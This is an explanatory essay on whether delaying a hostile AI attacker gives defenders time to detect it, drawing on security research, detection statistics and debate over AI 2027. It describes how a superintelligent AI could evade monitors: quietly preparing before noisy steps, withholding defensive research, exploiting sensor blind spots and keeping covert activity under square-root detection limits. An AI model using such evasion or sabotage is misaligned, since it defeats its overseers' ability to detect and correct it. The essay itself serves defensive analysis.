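# Stealthy and noisy attacks: does slowing an AI attacker give defenders a chance to detect it?

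## What does the hope placed in delay assume?

A *trace* is any lasting or visible effect from which an observer could infer an action, whether or not anyone does. An action is *noisy* if it is likely to leave a trace that stands out from normal activity, and *stealthy* if it is not. The difference is one of degree, and guessing passwords is near the noisy end. *Brute Force* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of hacking methods, describes it as risky for the intruder because wrong guesses show up as failed logins and can lock the account. The Russian group APT28, one of the entry's examples, typically made more than 300 attempts an hour (over 7,000 a day) against each account it targeted, and kept this up for hours or days.

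Another intruder gets hold of one employee's real password, waits a few months and logs in once. The log then shows an ordinary successful login. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), intruders with genuine credentials may use no malicious software, which makes them harder to detect. Some choose the accounts of people who have left the organisation and so won't notice anything odd. A careful observer may still notice that the login came at a strange hour, or from a country that the employee could not have reached since logging in at home. Password spraying, which has its own entry under MITRE's *Brute Force*, falls between these two attacks. The attacker tries one common password on many accounts, so that no single account collects enough failures to lock. Each failure could be a typing error, but an administrator who compares all the accounts may recognise the attack.

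The difference between noise and stealth has become important in arguments about *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning, hacking and persuasion. Some people who want to protect the world from a hostile one do not expect to make attacks impossible. They hope for something weaker, which is to make attacks slow and costly, so that the AI has to try many times or for a long time and somebody catches it trying. (Slowing the development of AI is a different policy, with different arguments behind it, though the same people often favour both.)

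Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out this kind of hope in detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin doubts that the attack would go so smoothly. He suggests that better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling infected people at once might cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these rough guesses give an eighteenfold reduction, enough to stop even measles from spreading. While these measures slowed the attack, sensors that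 read the genetic sequence of unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for a silent weapon to spread around the world undetected.

Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure in such a war would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. He does not promise that humanity would come out of the war well. This deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances, so a defence that the AI wrongly believes to be weak does not deter it.

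Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues asked what an AI would need to kill every human being. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he lists four requirements: the aim itself, control of the physical systems that do the damage, the ability to carry on without people, and the ability to persuade humans to help and to "hide its actions long enough for it to succeed". The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. Concealment might be hard in one of their scenarios, where an AI makes the Earth uninhabitable by heating it. The AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring, and it is hard to imagine a chemical industry on that scale leaving no trace. But Vermeer's team was considering extinction, and an AI that wanted only to seize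 power might have much less to hide. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the hope rests on five premises:

1. Defences force the attacker to make more attempts or to take more time.
2. Those attempts leave traces.
3. Someone recognises the traces as hostile.
4. The response comes before the attack succeeds.
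5. The response works.

If any of the five premises is false, this argument fails, though the defenders might still survive for another reason, such as the attack going wrong. It is also less likely that all five are true than that any particular one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%.

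Ordinary security experience supports the claim that defences force attackers to make more attempts. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, quoting his colleague David Bianco, points out that attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the network they have entered. They waste time and make mistakes, especially where the defender has planted decoys, and the extra effort gives the defender more opportunity to detect them. Attackers probe to learn what they don't know. A *probe* is an action taken to learn whether a defence can be beaten, such as scanning a network, testing a password or trying out part of an attack. (NIST, the American standards institute, defines the term more narrowly, as an attempt to access a system in order to learn about it.) But making an attack harder does not necessarily lead to more probes. An attacker that thinks well may respond to a strong defence with extra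 planning, which can give defenders nothing to detect.

A worse problem arises if the defences themselves come from AI. Abram Demski, in a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), observes that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. If a filter or sensor would hinder the coalition, the AIs could fail to invent it, or could supply a poor version. Buterin's case therefore requires several groups to have AI of roughly similar strength, and he acknowledges that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* is more sceptical, and regards defences like Buterin's as a stopgap, useful for months or years against AI of about human ability but not really effective against a superintelligence that can invent new strategies.

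The chain ends with the *response*, which is what the defender does after detection to stop the attack, such as cutting access or shutting a system down. *Detection* is the moment when a defender sees a trace and recognises it as hostile, so a trace in a log file that nobody has opened has not been detected. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework* (2024) makes a similar distinction, where "detect" covers finding and analysing possible attacks and "respond" covers action on an incident already detected. The *dwell time* is the time between an intruder's entry and detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated during 2025, up from 11 the year before. That figure leaves out intruders whom nobody has found yet.

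Whether a dwell time is short enough depends on how fast the attack moves. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access on to a second group, which does the real damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that needed an hour to react would have acted before the typical hand-off in 2022 but would now be too late. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the organisation learned of the intrusion from the intruders themselves, who in ransomware attacks make contact to demand payment.

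In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find no clear threshold at which an AI's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say these may not be enough. They also warn that containment may not work if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A late response is therefore more likely to be useless, so the fourth and fifth premises tend to fail together.

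Buterin requires that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, and that the AI cannot hack and disable everyone's defences at once. Without these conditions, an alarm could sound and nobody would be able to act on it. He thinks local control could go either way, and he admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. His last condition concerns whether people would recognise an attack at all. It requires that the AI does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to bother with defence.

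### Three ways to go unnoticed

Most of the dispute is about whether the attacker's attempts leave traces and whether someone recognises them. The hopeful side can cite an argument about ordinary network security from Bejtlich (2009), *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. The defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start a response, and the more systems the intruder touches, the likelier it is that somebody notices. This reverses the common saying in the field that an intruder needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to guard them all. But Bejtlich adds that it all depends on how much the defenders can see, which they often can't control because the security team does not own the computers.

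"Unnoticed" covers three different situations, which people often confuse. In one, the action leaves no trace that the defender can see. Much of an attacker's preparation is like this. MITRE's *Gather Victim Network Information* says that such research may take place outside the target's view, where ordinary controls do not work, so it recommends limiting what outsiders can find out. Intruders inside a network can also stay on devices that nobody monitors. Mandiant found spies in edge devices, the routers and similar machines that connect a network to the outside world and that typically lack standard monitoring. Hiring more people to read the logs does not help, because the logs do not exist. The defender has to install new sensors or reduce what the attacker can reach.

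In other cases the trace exists but nobody reads it. Dark Reading's *The Detection Trap* mentions breaches in which the detection tools worked but overworked security teams missed the alerts. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, whereas intrusions with the hidden program BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases, so the record of how the intruder got in was usually gone by the time anyone looked. Some intruders wipe the logs themselves, which is risky because a log that suddenly stops is also a trace, and Mandiant advises defenders to set an alert for it. Storing logs for longer and having more people or machines read them would address the problem of unread traces, and of the three problems this is probably the one where spending money helps most.

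Finally, someone may read the trace and misunderstand it. A fake browser update that installs a minor piece of malware looks like a routine nuisance, and Mandiant reports that teams hunting only for serious attacks often miss what it leads to until it is too late. Many of the alerts analysts receive are *false alarms*, raised by harmless activity, and a team that treated every one as an attack would have no time for other work. More sensors can make this worse. Defenders lack a way to tell hostile activity from the merely unusual, and the authority to act before they are certain. With AI, the difficulty starts earlier, since Somani and colleagues find no consensus on which warning signs to look for.

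In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo and the researcher Tom Davidson argued over a case of this kind, in which a company's AI secretly wants to take over and therefore avoids inventing the defences that would stop it. Davidson thought the AI would risk giving itself away. The staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI, and the company could then train it to stop holding back. Davidson doubted that a real company would go to so much trouble, but he was still more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

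Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI could be pioneering rules to keep itself from amassing too much power, but mostly isn't. Because people disagree about what the company should be doing, the public does not conclude that it is evil. He argued that employees who watched a superintelligent AI neglect certain projects would be in the same position, with a few suspecting the worst but failing to convince the others. Everyone in this scenario can see which projects the AI chooses, and the dispute is about how they would interpret those choices.

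Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought the comparison understated the employees' power. He argued that a company's staff have influence over their AI more like that of the US government and civil society combined over OpenAI than that of a few non-profits, and that pressure from all of them would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed in the case of a company whose entire staff wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. But he had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, while perhaps a few junior employees are afraid of it. The people who could shut the AI down would then see a gap in its work as a difference of priorities, even if it looked like sabotage to those employees.

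## When does slowing an attacker help the defender?

People who see what an AI is doing but don't recognise it as hostile won't respond, however long the attack takes. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook on physical security, applies a strict version of this principle to walls and doors. It allows designers to count the time an intruder needs to break through a barrier as time for guards to respond only if something detects the intruder before, at or near the outside of that barrier.

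Slowing an attacker gives defenders more time to respond only if the delay comes after detection. Suppose a burglar needs 20 minutes to cut through a steel door, and the building's only motion sensor is in the room behind it. The guards learn of the burglar only after the door is open, so a door that took 20 hours to cut would give them no more time to respond. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, applies the same rule to safes, the walls of rooms and the outside of the building.

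*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) describes the method that Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends for nuclear power stations. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor give no value to delay before detection, because it doesn't add to the time the guards have to respond. They count an alarm as detection only after somebody has judged it to be real.

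Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two different sensors, such as one for vibration and one for electric fields, to go off within a set time of each other. If each sensor raises one false alarm an hour and the limit is one minute, the two will coincide about once in 60 hours. But an intruder who fools either sensor will not set off the alarm.

It is therefore misleading to judge a building's security by the total time its barriers take to breach, because nobody may notice the intruder, or by the total chance of an alarm, because the guards may arrive too late. Whitehead and colleagues prefer to measure *timely detection*, the chance of detecting the intruder while the guards can still stop the attack. The last point on the intruder's route where detection gives the guards enough time is the *critical detection point*.

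### A worked example

For example, a vault might be inside a building with a fence around it. The guards need seven minutes to check an alarm and reach the vault. Each barrier has a sensor that can go off only at the moment an intruder breaches it.

| Barrier | Minutes to breach | Chance of an alarm | Minutes left after the breach | Alarm in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 | 0.5 | 11 | Yes |
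| Wall | 3 | 0.6 | 8 | Yes |
| Door | 2 | 0.7 | 6 | No |
| Vault | 6 | none | 0 | No |

The critical detection point is the breach of the wall. An intruder has a 0.5 chance of evading the fence sensor and a 0.4 chance of evading the wall sensor, so the chance of evading both is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The guards therefore have a 0.8 chance of interrupting the attack. The door sensor is the best of the three, but it doesn't improve those odds because the guards would arrive a minute late if it raised the alarm.

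If the vault's delay doubles to 12 minutes, an alarm at the door leaves the guards plenty of time to arrive, so the intruder must evade all three sensors to avoid interruption. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the chance of interruption rises to 0.94. Guards who could arrive in five minutes would have achieved the same result with the old vault. Doubling the fence's delay doesn't change the chance of interruption, because the extra minute passes before the first alarm can sound. If none of the alarms works, the chance of interruption is zero, however long the vault takes to open.

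The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If every intruder who fools the wall sensor has also fooled the fence sensor, the original chance of interruption is 0.6 instead of 0.8. An AI attacker may also be able to disable all the sensors at once by hacking the network that connects them to the guards.

Whitehead and colleagues assume that a well-informed intruder tries to avoid detection before the critical detection point and to save time after it. In the example, the intruder might spend an hour on the fence and another on the wall if this cut the chance of an alarm at each to 0.1. The guards' chance of interrupting the attack would fall to 0.19, and the intruder could then smash through the door and the vault as noisily as necessary. The two slow hours would do little to hurt the intruder's chances. A hostile AI could plan in the same way, spending months on whatever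 it can do quietly before taking the steps that are sure to attract attention. The defender's chances then depend mostly on whether those last steps take longer than the response.

The time guards have depends on what they want to prevent. In a scenario from *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* with an alarm at the fence, they have about two minutes to stop the intruder entering the building and about six to stop him reaching the sensitive material. If he is a thief, they may also catch him on the way out. A saboteur only has to reach the target, so Whitehead and colleagues design mainly against sabotage. An AI that wanted to destroy or seize something irreplaceable would be more like the saboteur.

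The October 2025 robbery at the Louvre shows how little time defenders can have to respond. Thieves broke in through a window, sawed into the display cases and left with eight pieces of jewellery in under eight minutes. According to The Irish Times' *Louvre jewellery heist inquiry exposes ignored warnings over unsecured window* (2026), a 2019 audit had recommended improving both the cases and the window. The museum replaced the cases, but a different department was responsible for the window and did nothing about it.

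Detection at the Louvre also went badly. The Associated Press' *Louvre thieves escaped with just 30 seconds to spare Senate inquiry finds* (2025) reports that only one of the two cameras covering the break-in point worked, that staff had too few screens to watch the footage live, and that the police first went to the wrong place. 6abc's *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier* reports that nobody called up the useful camera view until about four minutes after the robbery began. An official, Noël Corbin, told French senators that another 30 seconds might have been enough to catch the thieves. Tougher display cases, an earlier look at the camera view or the right address for the police could have provided those seconds. A stronger window would have been less certain to help, because it would have given the police more time only if someone had noticed the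 thieves while they were still outside it.

### Time-based security

The security writer Winn Schwartau introduced a version of this reasoning for computers in 1999, under the name *time-based security*. A system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is the protection time (how long the defences hold), D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react to it. His example is a jeweller's shop whose plate-glass window breaks at the first blow, so that P = 0. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, and robbers reckon on two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner's question is how much someone can steal in that time.

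Schwartau recommends assuming that P = 0 for computer networks as well. A bank can test how long its vault withstands a blowtorch, but nobody can test a firewall against an attack that has not been invented yet. In his illustration, a very good detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds. It takes another two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a computer and two minutes to fix the problem, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He thought this generous to the defender. It is 25 times as long as the 22-second hand-offs between criminal groups that Mandiant recorded for 2025.

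The formula seems kinder to barriers than the military handbook's rule, since it counts protection time from the start of the attack. Whether the two really differ depends on what triggers detection. If the alarm sounds when the intruder gets through the fence, a fence that takes ten minutes longer to cut adds ten minutes to P and ten minutes to D, and the defender gains nothing. But suppose that detection depends on a guard who walks past once an hour. An intruder who needs three minutes at the wall has a 1 in 20 chance of meeting the guard, and one who needs 30 minutes has a 1 in 2 chance. Delay before detection can therefore be useful after all, because it can make detection more likely. (In practice patrols miss a lot, and Whitehead and colleagues rate their chance of noticing an intruder as typically low.)

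Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for real values of P, D and R in a public database of security breaches. In the hacking and malware reports that gave exact figures, victims took an average of 198 days to discover the attack (150 incidents) and about 10 days to contain it (58 incidents). Only five reports gave the exact time the thieves took to get the data out, which ranged from two days to two months. Four of the five also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the thieves had the data before the victim discovered the attack. Farhang and Grossklags acknowledge that five cases prove little. A database of breaches will also contain few attacks that defenders stopped in time.

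They also turned Schwartau's idea into a game. The attacker strikes at regular intervals, and the defender checks the system at regular intervals and resets it after finding a takeover. Each side wants to control the system for as much of the time as possible without spending too much. Suppose the attacker strikes every 100 days, and the defender checks every 30 days, takes two days to find a takeover and takes three more to reset the system. A takeover then lasts 20 days on average, with 15 days until the next check and five for detection and reset, so the defender controls the system 80% of the time. This figure is the same whether the attack takes 5 days or 20, because a stronger barrier delays the takeover without shortening it.

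If the defender checks only every 200 days, the barrier affects the defender's share of control, but the speed of detection and reaction no longer does. The defender has control 27.5% of the time when an attack takes 5 days and 35% when it takes 20 days. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who rarely checks should invest only in protection, while one who checks often should concentrate on faster detection and reaction.

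This result comes partly from the assumption that the defender can detect only a completed takeover, never an attack in progress. If checks could catch the attacker at work, a slower attack would be riskier for the attacker, and protection time would also matter to defenders who check often. Even so, the result is surprising from the handbook's point of view, because barriers matter most to the defender who hardly ever checks. This happens because the game is about who holds the system over the long run. Each extra day the attacker spends getting in is a day the defender keeps control, whether or not anyone is watching.

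### Defences that do not wait for an alarm

In a contest for long-run control, the defender may not need to detect the attacker. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for something like a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by moving. Neither can see the other's moves or tell who is in control except by moving. A player's score is the share of time spent in control, minus a penalty for each move.

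Suppose that the attacker takes over a server every four weeks, and that the defender wipes and reinstalls it every week, with neither knowing the other's timetable. The attacker strikes in a quarter of the weeks, on average halfway between two resets, and loses the server at the next one. The attacker therefore has control for 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the time, and the defender has it for the other 87.5%. In general, if the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the defender's share is

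1 − α₁/(2α₀),

where α₁ is the attacker's rate of moves and α₀ is the defender's. The defender can achieve this without ever learning that there was an attacker. Someone who changes a password, for example, does not find out whether a thief had the old one.

Frequent resets can also make attacks unprofitable. If a takeover costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth, and the defender resets the server more often than every 20 days, an attacker that doesn't know the schedule gets less than ten days of control from the average takeover and would do better to give up. But an attacker that learns the server is reset every Sunday can take over just after each reset and keep control nearly all the time.

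In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues advise resetting at random intervals when the attacker can find out when the last reset happened. They also show that the defender benefits when each attack takes more resources. Against such an attacker, one random strategy gives the defender a score of about 0.13 if an attack takes the same resources as a reset, and 0.75 if it takes four times as many. A defender can make an attack take more resources by splitting a secret key between several servers, so that the attacker has to break into all of them.

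Resets and delay also reinforce each other, even if nobody detects the intruder. An intruder who needs ten uninterrupted days inside a server will never finish if the defender rebuilds it every week. If the job took two days, an intruder arriving at a random moment would finish five times out of seven. The delay helps in this way only if the rebuild removes the intruder completely and the intruder can't save progress elsewhere.

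An attacker's knowledge can go out of date in the same way. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* extends FlipIt to an attacker who needs time to search for the system's current state, while the defender can change that state. A stolen password, for example, stops working once its owner changes it. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 contests, and the defenders used part of a 30-minute head start to change credentials. Routine security updates help for a similar reason. If a software company issues them every month and an attacker needs six weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, the company may fix the flaw first without knowing that anyone was trying to exploit it.

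Delay may also give researchers time to invent better sensors or better ways of checking an AI's goals. This benefit is much less certain, because the attacker can use the time too, and delay helps whichever side improves faster. Humans might not improve faster than a superintelligence. If the hostile AI is itself doing the defensive research, as Demski feared, a longer delay could make things worse.

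Making an attack slow and expensive may also deter the attacker. Whitehead and colleagues accept that delay can deter, but they leave deterrence out of their calculations because it is so hard to measure. They warn that a site's defences may not be the reason nobody has attacked it. Similarly, an AI that has behaved well for a year may have no hostile aims, may have judged an attack too risky, or may still be preparing one.

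So slowing an attack that defenders haven't detected can still help if the defence changes in the meantime in a way that undoes the attacker's progress, if the attack comes to take more resources than it is worth, or if the defenders use the time to improve faster than the attacker does. But it is defensible to say that delay gives people time to respond to a particular attack only once they have detected it.

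These exceptions help least against the attacks that people fear most from a superintelligence. Van Dijk and colleagues intend their game for attackers who want lasting control, not those with a one-time mission. A defender who controls a server 87.5% of the time is well protected against a spy who reads the company's email, but poorly protected against an attacker who needs the server for only an hour, to copy itself elsewhere or release a weapon. To stop the second attacker, the defender has to reset the system or detect the attack before the attacker finishes. The people or machines that carry out the resets must also be outside the AI's control.

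Only some of Buterin's defences against a biological attack depend on detection. Cleaner air and stronger immune systems would slow the disease even if nobody knew it existed. Telling people at once that they are infected requires detecting the infection first, and without that step, by his figures, the other defences would not be enough to stop a disease as infectious as measles.

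## How does the risk of being noticed grow with each attempt?

Slowing an undetected attacker can help if the longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it. The simplest calculation treats attempts like rolls of a die. If the defender notices each attempt with probability p, whatever happened on the others, then the chance of noticing at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of noticing each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
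|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker who needs 100 attempts and will accept a 5% total risk of being noticed has to keep the risk of each attempt to about 0.05%. A hostile superintelligence with a lot to lose might accept only a much lower total risk.

The attacker can stop after succeeding, so the number of attempts depends on how likely each one is to work. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a separate chance p of alerting the defender, the attacker succeeds before the defender notices with probability s/(s + p). When s and p are both 1%, this probability is 50%. If a better defence cuts s to 0.1% and leaves p unchanged, it falls to 9%. But if the attacker then makes its attempts ten times quieter, cutting p to 0.1% as well, the probability returns to 50%, and the better defence has only made the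 attack take longer.

### Blind spots

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A sensor that misses a method once will probably miss it again, because it still has the same gap. If there is a 50% chance that a sensor can't see the attacker's method at all, and a 50% chance that it catches each attempt with probability 2%, the average chance of catching an attempt is 1%, as in the top row of the table. The chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts is then 43% instead of 63%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

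The attacker also learns from getting no reaction. If defenders visibly react to everything they notice, then after 100 attempts without a reaction there is an 88% chance that the attacker has found a blind spot. Most of its risk comes early, while it is finding out what the defender can see, and later attempts by the same method add very little risk. Defenders can make this knowledge less useful by occasionally changing their sensors or by using several that work in different ways.

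People also have blind spots, some of which an intruder can use every day. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) mentions old security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the defender. A failed attempt may make people watch more closely for the next one. A defender who keeps records can also combine traces that would mean nothing individually.

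### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection*. Readings arrive one at a time, their usual pattern changes at some unknown moment, and the observer wants to notice soon afterwards without raising too many false alarms. One of the best-known methods is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

For example, a company might normally see about 100 failed logins a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If the counts follow a bell curve, about two days in three fall between 90 and 110. An attacker then starts guessing passwords, which adds five failures to each day's count. If the company sounds an alarm whenever a day's count goes above 130, it will have a false alarm about once every two years, but will take 160 days on average to catch the attacker.

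With CUSUM, the company subtracts 102.5, halfway between the normal average and the average under attack, from each day's count. It adds the result to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. On normal days the total tends to fall by 2.5, so it stays near zero. During the attack it tends to rise by 2.5 a day. An alarm set at 80 goes off by mistake about as rarely as the single-day rule, but it catches the attacker after about 29 days.

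CUSUM generally scores each reading by the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading is under attack than in normal times. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see on a graph of the readings. In the paper's simulation, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 readings. A lower alarm threshold would have detected it sooner but would also have caused a false alarm long before the shift.

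The attacker can respond by slowing down. The next table shows roughly what happens if the company accepts one false alarm every two years and always knows which rate of guessing to tune its detector for. The second assumption is generous to the company.

| Extra failed logins a day | Average days until the alarm | Total guesses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 29 | 140 |
| 2.5 | 75 | 190 |
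| 1 | 208 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 352 | 180 |

An attacker who slows down from ten guesses a day to one gets about twice as many guesses before the alarm sounds. Slowing down further adds few guesses, because the total is already close to its maximum, but it does make the alarm less convincing. At half a guess a day, the alarm takes nearly a year to sound. The detector also goes off by mistake every two years, so a company that hears the alarm can't be at all sure that anyone is attacking.

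*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an attacker of this kind, who knows how many false alarms the defender will tolerate and chooses how much to disturb the readings. Against an attack of fixed size, the defender can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay in detection, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. If the attacker adapts, the delay can grow in direct proportion to that time. For two standard kinds of random variation, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the maximum total disturbance the attacker can add before detection grows with the square root of the average time between false alarms. If the company in the example accepted a false alarm every six months instead of every two years, the attacker's best total would fall by half, to about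 105 guesses.

### When most alarms are false

The company in the example has only one number to watch, but a large network produces an enormous number of events, almost all of them harmless. Suppose the network records a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and its detector flags 99% of hostile events and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day the detector raises about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. People who hear that a detector is 99% accurate tend to expect a much higher chance because they forget how rare hostile events are, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

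Axelsson worked through the problem for a small installation with a few dozen users, assuming a million records a day and two intrusions that each affected ten records. If a detector caught every hostile record and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught just 70% of hostile records, the share would still be 58%. The false alarm rate has a much larger effect on how believable an alarm is. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that people would ignore them. He also doubted that the detectors of his time could keep false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless records while catching at least half of the intrusions. His figures were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any network where hostile events are rare.

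So p in the repeated-attempts formula must be the chance that someone recognises an attempt as hostile, which may be far lower than the chance that a detector flags it. If the analysts in the first example have time to check 50 of their 1,010 daily alarms, chosen at random, the chance that they look at any particular hostile event is about 5% instead of 99%. The risk still grows with repetition. With ten hostile events a day, the analysts have a 40% chance of looking at one or more on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. At one attempt a day, the risk over the same five days would be about 22%.

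This calculation favours the defender because it assumes that analysts always recognise a hostile event when they check it. If all the attempts are well disguised in the same way, analysts who miss one will probably miss the next. An AI that read every alarm would remove the limit on analysts' time, but it would also make mistakes, and the same arithmetic would apply to them.

Defenders can deal with unreliable alarms by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is expensive, or ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. CUSUM also waits for evidence to accumulate, so no single reading has to be convincing. But waiting uses up time the defender may need to respond.

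### The square-root law

There is a mathematical limit on how much an attacker can hide from a defender who watches everything and weighs the evidence perfectly. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved this for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without letting a watcher, Willie, discover that she is transmitting. Willie takes n readings of a noisy channel and tries to decide whether it contains a signal. The amount of information Alice can safely send grows only with the square root of n. If she takes 100 times as long, she can send about ten times as much.

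Bash, Goeckel and colleagues explain the reason informally in *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015). The total power of the noise varies by chance, and the typical variation grows with the square root of the number of readings. A variation of about 100 units over 10,000 readings becomes about 1,000 units over a million. Alice can add roughly that much power without arousing suspicion. If she transmitted at a constant strength, her total would grow 100-fold while the variation grew only tenfold, so she would eventually stand out.

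The theorem uses a precise definition of hiding. Let α be the chance that Willie raises a false alarm when Alice is silent, and β the chance that he misses her when she transmits. Willie can always make α + β equal to 1 without looking at his readings, for instance by never raising an alarm (α = 0, β = 1). Alice is well hidden if even his best test satisfies

α + β ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε that she chooses, so that listening hardly helps him.

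The square root arises because the evidence from a weak signal grows with the square of the signal's power. If the noise has average power σ² and Alice's signal has a much smaller average power P, each reading gives Willie about P²/(4σ⁴) of evidence, and n readings give him n times as much. To keep that total fixed as n grows, Alice has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n, so her total power, nP, grows in proportion to √n. If she sends more than this allows, then as n increases either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. The same relationship explains the table of password guesses, since an attacker who halves its rate gives away only a quarter as much evidence each day.

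Researchers have found the same law in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which hacked devices in many homes flood a target with traffic. Ramtin, Nain and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental scaling laws of covert DDoS attacks*, considered an internet provider that counts the traffic leaving each home without looking at its contents. They proved that the traffic an attacker can send unnoticed grows with the square root of the number of homes it controls, so with 100 times as many homes it can send only ten times as much. Their tests with real traffic from thousands of home routers supported the result. Ramtin, Towsley and colleagues, in *Are Covert DDoS Attacks Facing Multi-Feature Detectors Feasible?*, found the same law for detectors that use several features of the traffic at once.

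In *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi (2026) applied the idea to a server whose operator secretly runs extra jobs. The customer sees only how many jobs the server completed in each busy period (a stretch of work between two idle moments), or how long each period lasted. Over n busy periods, the operator can hide a number of extra jobs proportional to √n. If the customer's own jobs keep the server busy half the time, then by the paper's formula the operator could hide about 49 extra jobs over 10,000 busy periods, out of about 20,000 jobs in total, and still keep α + β at 0.9 or more. Over a million busy periods, the limit would be about 490 extra jobs in two million. An AI using its owner's computers for its own purposes would have a similar problem if the owner kept accurate counts.

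Under this law, defenders gain time if they can force an attacker to do more, because an attacker who needs ten times as much hidden activity has to wait 100 times as long. But the limit on hidden activity keeps rising over time, so a patient attacker can eventually do any fixed amount.

### What the watcher has to know

The law depends mainly on the watcher knowing what normal noise looks like. In the proof, the noise follows a bell curve, and Willie knows its average power, which stays constant. If he is unsure of that power, he can't tell a faint signal from slightly louder noise. According to *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), Alice can then send at a steady rate with a low probability of detection, so the total she sends grows in proportion to time. The risk she will accept still limits that rate, which falls to zero as the accepted risk does.

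A watcher can often learn what is normal by measuring during quiet periods. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes how an accomplice can prevent this by transmitting noise of randomly varying strength, which makes past measurements a poor guide to current noise. Arghavani (2026) observes in *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* that much of the research in this field is now about ways to increase the watcher's uncertainty.

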